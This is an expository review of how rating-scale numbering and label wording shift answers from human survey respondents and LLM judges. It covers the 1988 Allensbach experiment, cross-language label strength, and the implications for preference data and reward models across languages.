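In July 1988, interviewers from the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked 1,032 West German adults how successful they had been in life. Each person saw a ladder of numbers from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The numbers ran from 0 to 10 for 480 people and from −5 to +5 for the other 552, with the version assigned at random.

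| Answer | 0 to 10 | −5 to +5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below the midpoint | 14% | 4% |
| At the midpoint (5 or 0) | 20% | 9% |
| Above the midpoint | 63% | 85% |
| Undecided | 3% | 2% |

On the scale from 0 to 10, 34 percent of people chose the midpoint or lower, compared with 13 percent on the scale from −5 to 5. About half of this 21-point difference comes from the midpoint alone, which fewer people chose when it was numbered 0. With the second scale's answers renumbered from 0 to 10, the average was 6.4 on the first scale and 7.3 on the second.

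The signed ladder also compressed the answers. On that ladder, 72 percent of answers fell between +2 and +4, while 46 percent fell on the matching steps from 7 to 9 on the other ladder. As Schwarz and colleagues point out, people who have mostly had success in life can choose only from the positive half of a signed scale.

### Absence or failure

Schwarz and colleagues think the numbers change what the bottom label means. "Not at all successful" suggests an absence of success when it appears next to a 0, but failure when it appears next to a −5. Someone who has done all right, with no great triumphs or disasters, belongs fairly low on the scale, perhaps at 2 or 3, if the bottom means no success, but in the middle if it means failure.

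People might also dislike giving themselves a negative number. To check this, the researchers gave 101 students an anonymous questionnaire. Half rated their own success and childhood happiness, and the other half rated their parents'. The signed scale raised the average rating from 5.96 to 7.38 for the students' own success and from 7.04 to 8.13 for their parents' success. Ratings of childhood happiness also rose. Both increases were somewhat larger for the students than for their parents, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. If vanity were the main cause, self-ratings should have risen clearly more than ratings of parents, although students may want to flatter their parents too.

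The questionnaire also varied the bottom label, which was "unsuccessful" for some students and "not so successful" for others. This made no detectable difference to the effect of the numbers. But the design split 101 students into eight groups of about 13, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

A third experiment removed self-image by having twenty-two students read the answers of two fictional people and guess facts about them. One man had rated his satisfaction with his health one step above the bottom. Students who saw this rating as a −4 guessed that he had visited a doctor 2.2 times in the past month, while those who saw it as a 1 guessed 1.0 times. When a man had rated his exam success two steps above the bottom, students guessed that he had failed 1.73 exams if they saw a −3 and 0.91 if they saw a 2. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the proposed mechanism and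 means that a scale's numbers can distort how people read a rating as well as how they give one.

### An opposite result on climate change

Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad (2007) found the same upward shift in two web surveys using scales of frequency and favourability, reported in *Color, Labels, and Interpretive Heuristics for Response Scales*. Answers moved towards the positive end when a seven-point scale ran from −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7. O'Muircheartaigh and colleagues got a similar result in a 1995 experiment when they asked whether television adverts were much more or much less entertaining than the programmes. Those endpoints are clear opposites, so confusion between absence and failure can't be the whole explanation.

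Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025), in *Between two minds*, report the reverse. Their data come from face-to-face interviews in 2015 with 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain. Five questions asked how climate change would affect people in the world, the respondent, the respondent's country, developing countries and nature. The answer scale ran from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive" and was numbered either −5 to +5 or 0 to 10. For the question about people in the world, 82 percent chose a number below the midpoint on the −5 to +5 scale, compared with 71 percent on the 0 to 10 scale. The −5 to +5 scale lowered the average for all five questions, by about 0.6 points after adjusting for country, age, sex and education. Bottoni and Aizpurua call the effects small (0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations).

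They suggest that climate change is an emotional subject and that people used the negative numbers to show how serious they think it is. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation might cover both surveys. A signed scale makes it obvious which side an answer belongs on. Someone who expects climate change to do moderate harm may choose 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, without thinking of 5 as "no harm". On the signed scale, harm has to be a negative number. Answers moved up in the German survey because most people had something good to report about their lives, and down in the climate survey because most had something bad to report. In both surveys, fewer people chose the midpoint when its number was 0.

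The figures for each country fit this explanation fairly well. British respondents were closest to neutral about the effect on themselves, averaging 4.12 on the 0 to 10 scale, and the signed scale lowered that average by only 0.06. Hungarians were most pessimistic about nature, averaging 2.36, and the signed scale lowered that average by 0.80. Across all fifteen combinations of country and question, lower averages on the unsigned scale went with bigger drops (a correlation of about 0.88).

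Some results don't fit this explanation. The German students gave their parents' childhoods an average of 5.38 on the unsigned scale, close to the middle, yet the average on the signed scale was 7.04. That increase looks more like the effect of the bottom label changing in meaning from "not happy" to "unhappy". The advert results don't fit either if viewers mostly found the adverts duller than the programmes, because their answers should then have moved down. Probably both effects exist, and a vague bottom label adds an upward shift that a clear one doesn't. The 2015 survey can't settle the matter because all its questions were about climate change, but a survey that used identical endpoints for pleasant, dull and unpleasant subjects could.

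### Two meanings of "anchor"

Survey researchers call a labelled endpoint an *anchor* because it fixes what the numbers on a scale refer to. Psychologists use the same word for an earlier number that pulls a later judgment towards it. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 percent after the 10 and 45 percent after the 65.

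A judge model's anchor, in the psychologists' sense, could be a score from an earlier round of grading. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. Another also described the text as a revision and gave its attempt number and earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier score at random from between 0 and 3.99, so it contained no information about the text.

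Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the earlier score. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and between 0.03 and 0.27 for the other five. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change.

The effect of showing a judge an earlier score may not be anchoring in quite the classic sense, since an earlier score of 1.0 should then lower the new score more than a 3.9 does. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 without an earlier score and 4.36 with one, and the size of the earlier score hardly mattered. On a summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so a judge could also have treated it as evidence that the text had failed before. That inference would be sensible in a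 real workflow, but it was wrong here. Testing earlier scores above 4, or an irrelevant number in the same place, would help to separate the two explanations.

Words can have the same effect as numbers. Kapetanovic and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 messages from a system that sorts marketing campaigns into "compliant", "drifting" and "shaft" (prohibited content). Another model had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 classified 21.6 percent of these correctly when it didn't see the wrong label and 11.3 percent when it did. It had classified another 167 messages correctly on its own, but when it was shown a wrong label for each, it switched to that label for 17 of them. These results make it more plausible that a judge model would mix another rater's "much better" with its own opinion.

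An instruction to ignore the earlier verdict eliminated the accuracy loss on the marketing messages. It didn't help on the one summary where the researchers tried it with numerical scores, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop there from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Leaving earlier verdicts out of the prompt is the reliable remedy.

Some developers add anchors on purpose. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a method that shows the judge one scored example from the same category before each new answer, to keep its use of the scale steady. The example illustrates what a number means, but it may also pull the next score towards its own.

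### Sixteen scales for the same texts

Language models learned from text that people wrote, so they might be expected to react to the numbers on a scale as people do. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, tested five models on 16 scale designs. The scales allowed decimals or only whole numbers, had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, and did or did not include negative numbers. The models rated the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. To compare scales, the researchers converted each score to a position between 0 and 1:

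position = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Changing one feature of the scale shifted a text's score by about 0.10 on average. It also moved about 20 percent of texts into a different category when the range was divided into equal thirds (for example, "not toxic", "moderately toxic" and "extremely toxic").

Rounding explains part of the difference between decimal and whole-number scores. On three-point scales, switching between the two moved scores by 0.146, and rounding alone would move them by 0.125 if they were evenly spread. On 21-point scales, rounding should move scores by only about 0.01, yet they moved by 0.078. Some of the remainder may be random, because a model can score the same text differently on two runs with the same scale.

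Toxicity was by far the most sensitive task. Between 29 and 40 percent of comments changed category, compared with 8 to 10 percent of film reviews. On signed scales with decimals, the models put 47 to 52 percent of comments in the most toxic third of the scale, compared with 12 to 22 percent on the matching unsigned scales. They seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic", although the instructions gave that meaning to the lowest score. For example, a model might give a comment it finds mildly toxic a 2. On a scale from −5 to +5, that score is 70 percent of the way up and counts as extremely toxic, while on a scale from 0 to 10 it is only 20 percent of the way up.

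This resembles how the Germans responded. A harmless comment merely lacks toxicity, just as an uneventful life merely lacks success, so −5 seems wrong for either. Negative numbers cause less trouble for film reviews, which can be positive or negative. But toxicity was the only one of the three qualities without a natural opposite, and Jo and colleagues caution that something else about the task could be responsible.

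Rubrics that split each quality into several dimensions didn't make the scores any steadier. They changed the average sensitivity by less than one percentage point.

### Where the comparisons of judges disagree

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, from the same month, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion. They combined ten models, four scales and three prompt lengths, and compared the scores with human ratings of about 500 sentences for sentiment and 500 for toxicity. In the table, bias is how far a judge's average score is from the human average, and error is how far, on average, its score for a single sentence is from the human rating. Both are in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

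| Scale | Sentiment bias | Sentiment error | Toxicity bias | Toxicity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

Vaugrante and Hagendorff consider most of these judges reliable because the average bias is only 0.11 points, or about 0.02 of the scale. But scores that are too high and too low cancel out in that average. The average error, where they don't cancel out, is 0.49 points, or about 0.08 of the scale, which is close to the 0.10 that Jo and colleagues report. The two teams therefore disagree more about whether the variation matters than about how much there is. It may not matter to a developer who compares the averages of two chatbots, but it probably does to one who trains on individual scores.

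They agree that signed scales inflate toxicity. But the people in this study rated toxicity only from 1 to 7, with 1 defined as "not at all toxic". If they had used −3 to 3, their ratings might have risen too, which would have made the models' apparent bias smaller.

The studies differ on whether longer instructions help. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, they reduced the inflation on the signed scale. The longest prompts in that experiment explained every number on the scale and included many scored examples, while the rubrics of Jo and colleagues mainly explained what counts as toxicity. A judge that misreads the scale probably needs its numbers explained. Neither study compared the two kinds of instructions directly.

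Findings also differ on how fine a scale should be. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked twelve graduate students and six models to score 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement between the average human and the average model with a coefficient that equals 1 when the scores are identical. The coefficient was 0.853 for 0 to 5, 0.805 for 0 to 10 and 0.840 for 0 to 100. Vaugrante and Hagendorff, by contrast, found smaller errors on the finer scales.

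Differences in the scales' precision help reconcile the two findings. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so even their 0 to 5 scale permitted fine distinctions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges gave whole numbers from 1 to 7, which can't match a human average of 4.4 exactly, whereas a score out of 100 can come very close.

The case for 0 to 5 is also fairly weak. Its lead over 0 to 100 is tiny given that the study used 150 items, and the best scale varied by task. The 0 to 100 scale did best for judging how similar two sentences are, and 0 to 10 did best for open-ended chat answers. The human raters may partly explain the poor overall result for 0 to 10, since the six men among them agreed with each other noticeably less on that scale than on the other two. Kapetanovic and colleagues nonetheless cite this study as a reason for choosing 0 to 5.

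### Numbers that models prefer

Negative numbers had little effect on average scores when a model judged the quality of answers. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on thirteen ranges and converted the results to a scale of 0 to 100. On six benchmarks, the averages for −5 to 5 were within two points of those for 0 to 5. Quality has a natural opposite, as sentiment does, which may explain why the results differed from those for toxicity. The judge also gave 79 percent of answers full marks on the 0 to 5 scale, and an excellent answer gets the top score whether or not the scale includes negative numbers.

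Individual scores were less stable than the averages. On IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, the scores of 21 percent of answers changed by more than 10 points when the scale ran from −5 to 5 instead of from 0 to 5.

Odd endpoints caused far bigger problems. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave a 7.0 in 58.5 percent of cases, apparently because of a bias toward round numbers. A 7.0 converts to 80 out of 100, while the usual 5 out of 5 converts to 100. Both scores probably correspond to "excellent", but the conversion assumes that the judge used the whole range.

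Instructing the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer reduced the differences between scales. On a set of mathematics problems, the share of scores that differed from the 0 to 5 scale by more than 10 points fell from 64.8 to 3.2 percent. On the open-ended questions of Arena-Hard, it fell only from 97.1 to 71.6 percent. "Excellent" leaves more room for interpretation on an open-ended question than "fully correct" does on a mathematics problem.

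### Numbering preference labels

None of these experiments asked people or models to say how much better one answer is than another, so applying their results to preference labels is an inference. Suppose a developer has seven labels, from "Response 1 is much better" through "about the same" to "Response 2 is much better", and can number them from −3 to 3 or from 1 to 7. The choice can matter while a rater is looking at the numbers, or when a language model reads them as text. It doesn't matter once the labels are in a file, because subtracting 4 from the 1-to-7 numbers gives the −3-to-3 numbers.

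Schwarz and colleagues advise researchers to include negative numbers on scales that run between two opposites, and to number scales that measure the amount of one thing from 0 upwards. A comparison of two responses runs between opposites, which favours a scale from −3 to 3. "Slightly better" is then −1 or 1, equally far from zero whichever response the rater prefers. On a scale from 1 to 7, it is 3 or 5, and "Response 1 is much better" is 1, which a rater could mistake for a low mark.

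The signed scale puts a −3 next to praise for Response 1, so raters who avoid negative numbers would favour Response 2. Meta's format for Llama 2 prevents this bias by asking which response is better and then, separately, how much better it is. The second question measures an amount that starts near zero, so the numbers 0 to 3 suit it and neither response gets a negative number.

Labelling every step of a scale should somewhat reduce the effect of its numbers. In *Words, numbers, and visual heuristics in web surveys*, Toepoel and Dillman found that the numbers at the ends of a five-point scale affected answers only when the steps in between had no labels. Jo and colleagues' judge models behaved a little like this. Adding or removing negative numbers changed the category of 24.4 percent of texts on scales with decimals, which labelled only the ends and the middle. It changed 16.3 percent on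 whole-number scales, most of which also labelled the steps in between. HelpSteer describes every option with a phrase, so its numbers probably matter less than those on a form that labels only the two ends.

A scale's numbers and endpoints are more likely to distort ratings of a single answer than comparisons between two, especially when the quality being rated, such as verbosity, has no clear opposite. If a form numbered verbosity from −2 to 2 and labelled only the ends, raters might give 0 to any answer that isn't wordy, and so use only three of the five steps.

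## How evaluative words differ between languages and countries

A word can express a stronger judgment in one country than in another, even when both speak the same language. In 2018 the polling company YouGov asked people in Britain and the United States to each score a selection of 40 words and phrases from 0 ("very negative") to 10 ("very positive"). *How good is “good”?* (Smith, 2018) reports the British results, and YouGov published the American ones separately.

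| Word or phrase | Britain | United States | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| abysmal | 1.21 | 2.55 | +1.34 |
| appalling | 1.34 | 2.64 | +1.30 |
| terrible | 1.75 | 2.23 | +0.48 |
| very bad | 1.76 | 2.22 | +0.46 |
| mediocre | 4.29 | 4.28 | −0.01 |
| average | 5.09 | 5.43 | +0.34 |
| excellent | 8.95 | 8.67 | −0.28 |
| outstanding | 9.11 | 8.59 | −0.52 |
| perfect | 9.16 | 8.75 | −0.41 |

Smith thinks the results largely support the stereotype that Britons are less enthusiastic. Of the 31 words that averaged below 8 in both countries, Britons gave 28 a lower score than Americans did. But Britons gave higher scores to eight of the nine most positive words, so the American averages are closer to the middle at both ends of the scale.

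Careless answers could produce much of this pattern. If 10 percent of British respondents answered at random, with an average of 5, the British score for "very bad" would rise from 1.76 to 2.08 and that for "perfect" would fall from 9.16 to 8.74, both close to the American scores.

Britons consider "abysmal" worse than "very bad", while Americans consider it slightly milder. Carelessness doesn't explain this difference. It would raise "abysmal" only to 1.59, and a habit that affects all words equally can pull their averages together but can't reverse their order. Either "abysmal" is a weaker word in America, or more Americans are unsure what it means and give it a middling score.

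People within each country disagree too. 66 percent of Britons and 55 percent of Americans rated "average" exactly 5. The British mean for "not bad" was almost the same as for "average", at 5.13, but only 33 percent of Britons gave it a 5. So two labels can have nearly the same mean strength but very different spread.

The British scores also show how uneven the steps on an ordinary quality scale can be. "Terrible" scored 1.75, "bad" 2.60, "average" 5.09, "good" 6.92 and "excellent" 8.95. The step from "bad" to "average" is almost three times as large as the one from "terrible" to "bad".

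### Stronger feelings on foreign scales

Many people who rate products or AI answers read the labels in a second language. De Langhe, Puntoni and colleagues (2011), in *The Anchor Contraction Effect in International Marketing Research*, found that people report stronger emotions on such scales than on scales in their native language. Their explanation is that emotional words feel weaker in a second language, because people have fewer and less emotional memories attached to them. A given feeling then seems closer to the label at the end of the scale:

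rating = highest number on the scale × strength of feeling / strength of top label

Suppose someone's happiness has a strength of 30 and they rate it on a scale from 0 to 6, where 6 is labelled "very happy". If "very happy" has a strength of 60 in their native language, the rating is 3. If the English phrase has a strength of only 50, the rating is 3.6. The researchers call this the *anchor contraction effect* because the weaker endpoint, or anchor, effectively shortens the scale.

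The researchers ran nine experiments. The effect size in the table is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The scales differ in length, and the figures for experiments 5 and 6 are the distances of ratings from the midpoint.

| Experiment | What people rated | Native-language scale | Second-language scale | Effect size |
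|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emotions from tasting a chocolate | 3.02 | 3.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Emotions in a short film | 3.43 | 3.95 | 0.68 |
| 3 | Happiness from an advert | 2.76 | 3.60 | 0.63 |
| 4 | Emotional intensity of adverts | 4.33 | 4.79 | 0.36 |
| 5 | Love or hate for an armchair | 1.39 | 2.03 | 0.64 |
| 6 | Sadness or happiness from adverts | 1.23 | 1.49 | 0.57 |
| 7 | Happiness and sadness after a study session | 2.55 | 3.39 | 1.20 |
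| 8 | Happiness and sadness in a film | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.70 |
| 9 | Emotional intensity of adverts | 3.23 | 3.73 | 0.71 |

The first experiment took place in Brussels with 120 people who spoke Dutch, French and English. About half were native Dutch speakers and the rest were native French speakers. The effect was about the same in both groups, so it is unlikely to have arisen just because one language had stronger labels. The other experiments used Dutch students and English scales.

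The second and third experiments tested the proposed cause. In the second, 61 students rated ten emotions in a film without dialogue, and 88 others judged how much stronger the Dutch word for each emotion felt than the English one. The effect tended to be larger for emotions with a bigger difference in felt strength (a rank correlation of 0.73). It was no weaker for words that look alike in the two languages, such as "hate" and "haat", so poor comprehension is an unlikely cause.

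In the third, 112 students rated how strong "feeling happy" felt in each language, then rated an advert. They rated the Dutch phrase about 12 percent stronger. Adjusting for each student's rating of the phrase reduced the effect of the scale's language from 0.83 to 0.66 points, so the measured strength of the label explains about a fifth of the effect. The true share could be larger, because one mark on a line is a rough measure of how strong a phrase feels.

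### When the effect disappears

The effect seems to be limited to emotions. In the fourth experiment, the scale's language made no clear difference to whether adverts seemed "informative" or "good". In the fifth, it changed how strongly people said they loved or hated the armchair but not whether they called it "well made" or "poorly made". Labels such as "better" and "much better" are closer to "good" and "well made" than to "love", so the effect may not apply to them. However, De Langhe and colleagues suspect that the effect might appear for "good" if people were asked how they feel about an advert instead of what they think of it.

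The language of the thing people rate also affects the ratings. In the fourth experiment, adverts seemed more emotional in Dutch than in English, the opposite of the effect found with the scales. The two effects nearly cancelled out when both languages changed together, with Dutch adverts on a Dutch scale averaging 4.55 and English adverts on an English scale averaging 4.66. An annotator who reads both the answers and the labels in a second language might therefore give much the same ratings as a native speaker.

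Labelling every step didn't remove the effect in the sixth experiment, but its 66 participants were too few to rule out a moderate reduction. Adding pictures, which show how strong each step is without relying on the words, worked better. When de Langhe and colleagues put sad or happy faces of increasing intensity beside the numbers, the averages were 2.22 on the Dutch scale and 2.21 on the English one. With red circles of increasing intensity, the average was 3.46 on both scales.

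Frances, Pueyo and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Foreign Smiles*, found no effect of language on how people rated faces. Their two experiments had 84 and 130 native Spanish speakers, half working in Spanish and half in English. Participants rated faces blended in six steps from happy to sad, using both a verbal scale and a scale of six shades of grey. The average ratings in the two languages differed by 0.02 points in the first experiment and 0.08 in the second, well within what chance would produce.

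Similar averages alone wouldn't rule out anchor contraction. On a scale from sad to happy, weaker labels should make people rate happy faces as happier and sad faces as sadder, and these changes could cancel out in the average. But Frances and colleagues also checked whether the ratings of happy and sad faces were further apart in English. They found no clear difference.

The design may explain the conflict. There were six labels for six kinds of face, so participants could match the saddest face to the saddest label without considering how strong the label felt. In the second experiment, they rated all the faces on the grey scale before they saw the verbal one. Some may have remembered which step they had chosen, much as the red circles had helped the Dutch students. Anchor contraction is probably real but easily disrupted, and it is most likely to occur when people have only the words to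 go by.

### Everyday labels attract more answers

Anchor contraction is an example of the *intensity account*, which holds that people choose stronger labels less often because fewer opinions are strong enough to fit them. Weijters, Geuens and Baumgartner propose a *familiarity account* instead in *The Effect of Familiarity with the Response Category Labels on Item Response*. They think people process everyday phrases more easily and take that ease as a sign that the answer is right.

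Researchers used two Dutch labels to test whether a label's strength or its familiarity has more effect on how often people choose it. On scales from 0 to 10, people rated "volledig eens" ("completely agree") 9.56 for strength and 8.59 for familiarity, and "sterk eens" ("strongly agree") 7.89 and 3.62. People should therefore choose "volledig eens" less often than "sterk eens" if strength matters more, and more often if familiarity does.

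Weijters and colleagues gave 218 people 16 statements on unrelated subjects. People chose an endpoint 4.4 times on average when the labels at both ends of the scale used "completely", compared with 3.1 times when they used "strongly". This supports the familiarity account. Older people were more likely to say that they avoided food high in cholesterol, but the wording affected this relationship, which was more than twice as steep with "completely" as with "strongly".

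The result was less consistent in a second experiment with 982 English and French speakers, who each saw one of six endpoint labels in their language. Across five combinations of country and language, people chose endpoints more often when the label was more familiar, but familiarity explained only 14 percent of the variation. The pattern held in France, French-speaking Canada and the United States, but was slightly reversed in Britain and English-speaking Canada. In Britain, "extremely agree" was the least familiar of the six labels, yet people chose endpoints most often when they saw it. With only about 30 people per label in each place, chance could account for many of these differences.

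The third study was much larger, with 13,520 people in 17 European regions. Weijters and colleagues estimated how familiar each endpoint label was by dividing its number of search engine results by the number for plain "agree" or "disagree". This measure explained 46 percent of the variation in how often people chose endpoints. People in France chose an endpoint 87 times for every 100 times they chose an answer one step from the ends, compared with 44 times in Britain and 30 in Slovakia.

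Language seemed to matter at least as much as nationality. Germans and German-speaking Swiss, who read the same labels, had figures of 61 and 60, while French-speaking Swiss had 76. In Belgium, the figure was 68 for French speakers and 44 for Dutch speakers. Familiarity doesn't fully explain the differences, because the Polish and British endpoint labels were almost equally familiar by this measure, but the figure was 68 in Poland. The study also didn't measure how strong the labels were, so some popular labels may have been weaker as well as more common.

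### Evidence from Slovenian and German

Šulc, Erčulj and Mihelič tested the familiarity account with 532 Slovenian smartphone users in *Translation Symmetry and Familiarity of End-Point Anchor Points in Likert Scales* (2025). One group could choose "Se popolnoma strinjam" ("completely agree") and the other "Močno se strinjam" ("strongly agree"), a literal translation from English that sounds unnatural in Slovenian. On average, 66.2 people chose "completely agree" for each of the 26 questions, and 51.7 chose "strongly agree".

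These counts exaggerate the difference because the first group had 276 people and the second 256. As shares of each group, they are 24.0 and 20.2 percent. The reported test narrowly reached statistical significance (t = 2.01), but it used the raw counts, and adjusting for group size lowers t to about 1.4. However, the test also treated the 26 questions as if each group had answered different ones, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The experiment is consistent with the Dutch result but adds only modest support.

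In a German experiment, Schick, Behr and colleagues (2026, *Is there a Single Best Way how to Word a Typical English*) gave each of 1,010 people one of four German versions of the same agreement scale. One version used "stark" ("strongly") for the endpoints, while the others used phrases closer to "completely". People chose the endpoints about equally often in all four. The few differences between versions came mostly from people without a university entrance qualification.

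Each version had about 250 respondents, more than twice as many as in the Dutch experiment, so an effect as large as the Dutch one should have shown up. But the German versions also differed in other labels, so two effects could have cancelled each other out. Schick and colleagues also didn't measure how familiar the labels were. Familiarity may matter only when one label sounds very odd, as "sterk eens" does in Dutch.

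The two accounts make opposite predictions for people who read labels in a second language. Foreign labels feel weaker, which should make people choose the endpoints more often, but they are also usually less familiar, which should have the opposite effect. The Dutch students chose higher numbers in English with emotional words, as the intensity account predicts. Neither effect was visible with "good" and "well made".

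### Rating the labels directly

Researchers can find out how strong a translated label is by asking the people who use it. *Respondents' ratings of expressions from response scales* (Mohler, Smith and Harkness, 1998) describes a 1995 study in which 117 Americans and 221 Germans rated expressions of agreement from 0 to 20. Most translations received ratings close to those of the originals. The table shows the median ratings for a common five-point scale.

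| English label | German label | American rating | German rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | Stimme voll und ganz zu | 19 | 20 |
| Agree | Stimme zu | 16.5 | 18 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | Weder zustimmen noch ablehnen | 10 | 10 |
| Disagree | Lehne ab | 3.5 | 3 |
| Strongly disagree | Lehne stark ab | 1 | 1 |

The steps between labels are very unequal in both languages. In English, the step from the middle to "agree" is 6.5 points, but the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is only 2.5. In German, the same steps are 8 and 2 points.

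The countries differed most on the plain word "agree". Mohler and colleagues report an average rating of 19.05 for "stimme zu" and 16.00 for "agree". The German average can't be right if the median of 18 is, because half of the ratings would be 18 or lower and the rest at most 20, giving an average of at most 19. The median still suggests that "stimme zu" is the stronger expression, but by less than the averages imply.

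Developers could use such ratings to choose translations with matching strengths. For example, the closest German match for "agree", rated 16.00, is "stimme ziemlich zu", rated 16.33, although a translator would normally use that phrase for "agree a lot". Alternatively, they could keep the usual translations and store the measured strengths instead of the numbers 1 to 5.

Both methods assume that people understand a label the same way on its own as they do beside the other options on a form. A German may read "stimme zu" alone as full agreement, but as something weaker when "stimme voll und ganz zu" is the next option. The methods also assume that people in both countries use the numbers from 0 to 20 in the same way. Mohler and colleagues warn that school grades or lucky numbers could affect ratings in some places.

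Weijters and colleagues propose matching labels across languages by familiarity, using search results. For a survey in Britain and France, they suggest pairs such as "strongly" with "fortement" and "completely" with "complètement". In their own survey, the second pair matched better. Britons rated the familiarity of "strongly agree" at 0.85, while the French rated "fortement d'accord" at only 0.15. "Completely" and "complètement" were close in both familiarity (1.24 and 1.07) and strength (1.10 and 0.93). This suggests that asking people is safer than relying on search results alone.

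### Word meaning and response style

A *response style* is a tendency to prefer certain options whatever the question is about. People with an extreme style favour the ends of a scale, people with a midpoint style favour the middle, and people with an acquiescent style tend to agree. If Germans rate "stimme zu" higher than Americans rate "agree", the German phrase may be stronger, or Germans may favour high numbers whatever they are rating.

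Germans rated the translations of "very much agree" and "agree a lot" 0.7 and 0.9 points lower than Americans rated the originals. A general habit of choosing extremes should have raised those ratings too. So at least some of the difference in ratings of "agree" probably comes from the word itself, as with "abysmal" in the YouGov survey.

Differences in how a scale is translated can also be mistaken for a national response style, such as a cultural preference for extreme answers. *Agreement answer scale design for multilingual surveys* (Villar, 2009) examined survey data from more than 40 countries. Some translations used plain "agree" as the second label, and others used a weaker phrase such as "somewhat agree". People chose the endpoints more often when the label was weaker, probably because those who simply agreed found "somewhat" too mild and chose "strongly agree" instead.

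The German experiment casts some doubt on this result. Two of its four versions used the weaker phrase, but people given those versions didn't choose the endpoints more often. Schick and colleagues assigned the versions at random, whereas Villar compared countries that may also differ in other ways. However, the German versions with the weaker phrase also used "completely" to label the endpoints, a strong word that may have put some people off choosing them.

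### What this could do to preference data

None of these studies asked people to compare AI answers, so applying their findings to preference datasets is an inference. An overly strong translation of "better" could produce the shift in the earlier example, where people start saying "better" at 1.0 in Mira's country and at 1.5 in Tom's.

If a developer kept only judgments labeled "better" or stronger, as Meta did for Llama 3, then at a reward gap of 1.2 it would keep 77 judgments from Tom's country for every 100 from Mira's. People from Tom's country would have less influence on the reward model only because of a translation.

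A response style would move all the thresholds. If people in Tom's country favour extremes, "better" might start at 0.7 and "much better" at 1.75, compared with 1.0 and 2.5 in Mira's. When the gap between two answers is 1.2, 37 percent of people in Tom's country would choose "much better", compared with 21 percent in Mira's. A loss that weights each comparison by its label would then overweight the judgments from Tom's country. Acquiescence should matter less, because a choice between two answers has no option that means "agree".

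Extreme response styles and mistranslated labels need different corrections. Dividing each annotator's labels by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum do with amounts of money, would remove much of the effect of an extreme style. It would do little about a single mistranslated label, which needs a better translation or its own threshold. Neither correction is safe if the answers in one language really differ more in quality, because then the stronger labels are accurate.

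The milder labels from HelpSteer3's multilingual annotators may be an example, although their prompts and annotation company also differed. If the annotators read the labels in English as a second language, anchor contraction would predict stronger labels, while the familiarity account could explain milder ones.

To isolate the effect of the labels, bilingual annotators could judge the same pairs of answers twice, some weeks apart, with only the labels changing language. Consistent differences between the two sets of judgments would come from the labels, since the people and the answers would be the same. Annotators from different countries could also judge shared pairs on a scale that uses colours instead of words. Any remaining differences between countries would have to come from response style or actual preferences.

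Colours or faces might also help on the rating form itself, as they did for the Dutch students. Numerical definitions next to the labels might help too, since they reduced differences between languages in the climate surveys. But none of these studies tested either remedy on words such as "better".

Feedback-conditioned training would need a different solution, because the model learns from the words themselves. If a Briton and an American both call an answer "abysmal", the training text is the same, although the Briton probably means something worse. The model can learn only a mixture of the two meanings unless the data also include each rater's country.

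## Automated scoring of the same answers in 23 languages

Human raters in different countries attach different strengths to the same label. Automated raters have a related problem, because they score the same answer differently depending on its language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four judge models and four reward models the same questions and answers in 23 languages. The judges read instructions in the language of each question and answer and returned a whole number from 1 to 5. The reward models read only the question and the answer.

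The material came from RewardBench and its multilingual version, *M-RewardBench*. Zhou and colleagues describe the translations as professional human work, but Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), who built the multilingual version, report that they used Google Translate and then checked and filtered the results by hand. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with the original preference in 94 to 98 percent of the final pairs they checked, so translation generally didn't change which answer was better.

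Each pair contains a good answer and a bad one. The Cambridge scores for single answers cover only the bad ones, because scores for good answers cluster near the top of the scale.

### Higher scores for less common languages

Averaged over the four judges, scores ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi. The table shows four of the languages.

| Judge | English | Italian | Hebrew | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
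| Aya Expanse 32B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.28 | 3.25 | 3.84 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.97 | 3.05 | 3.24 | 3.57 |
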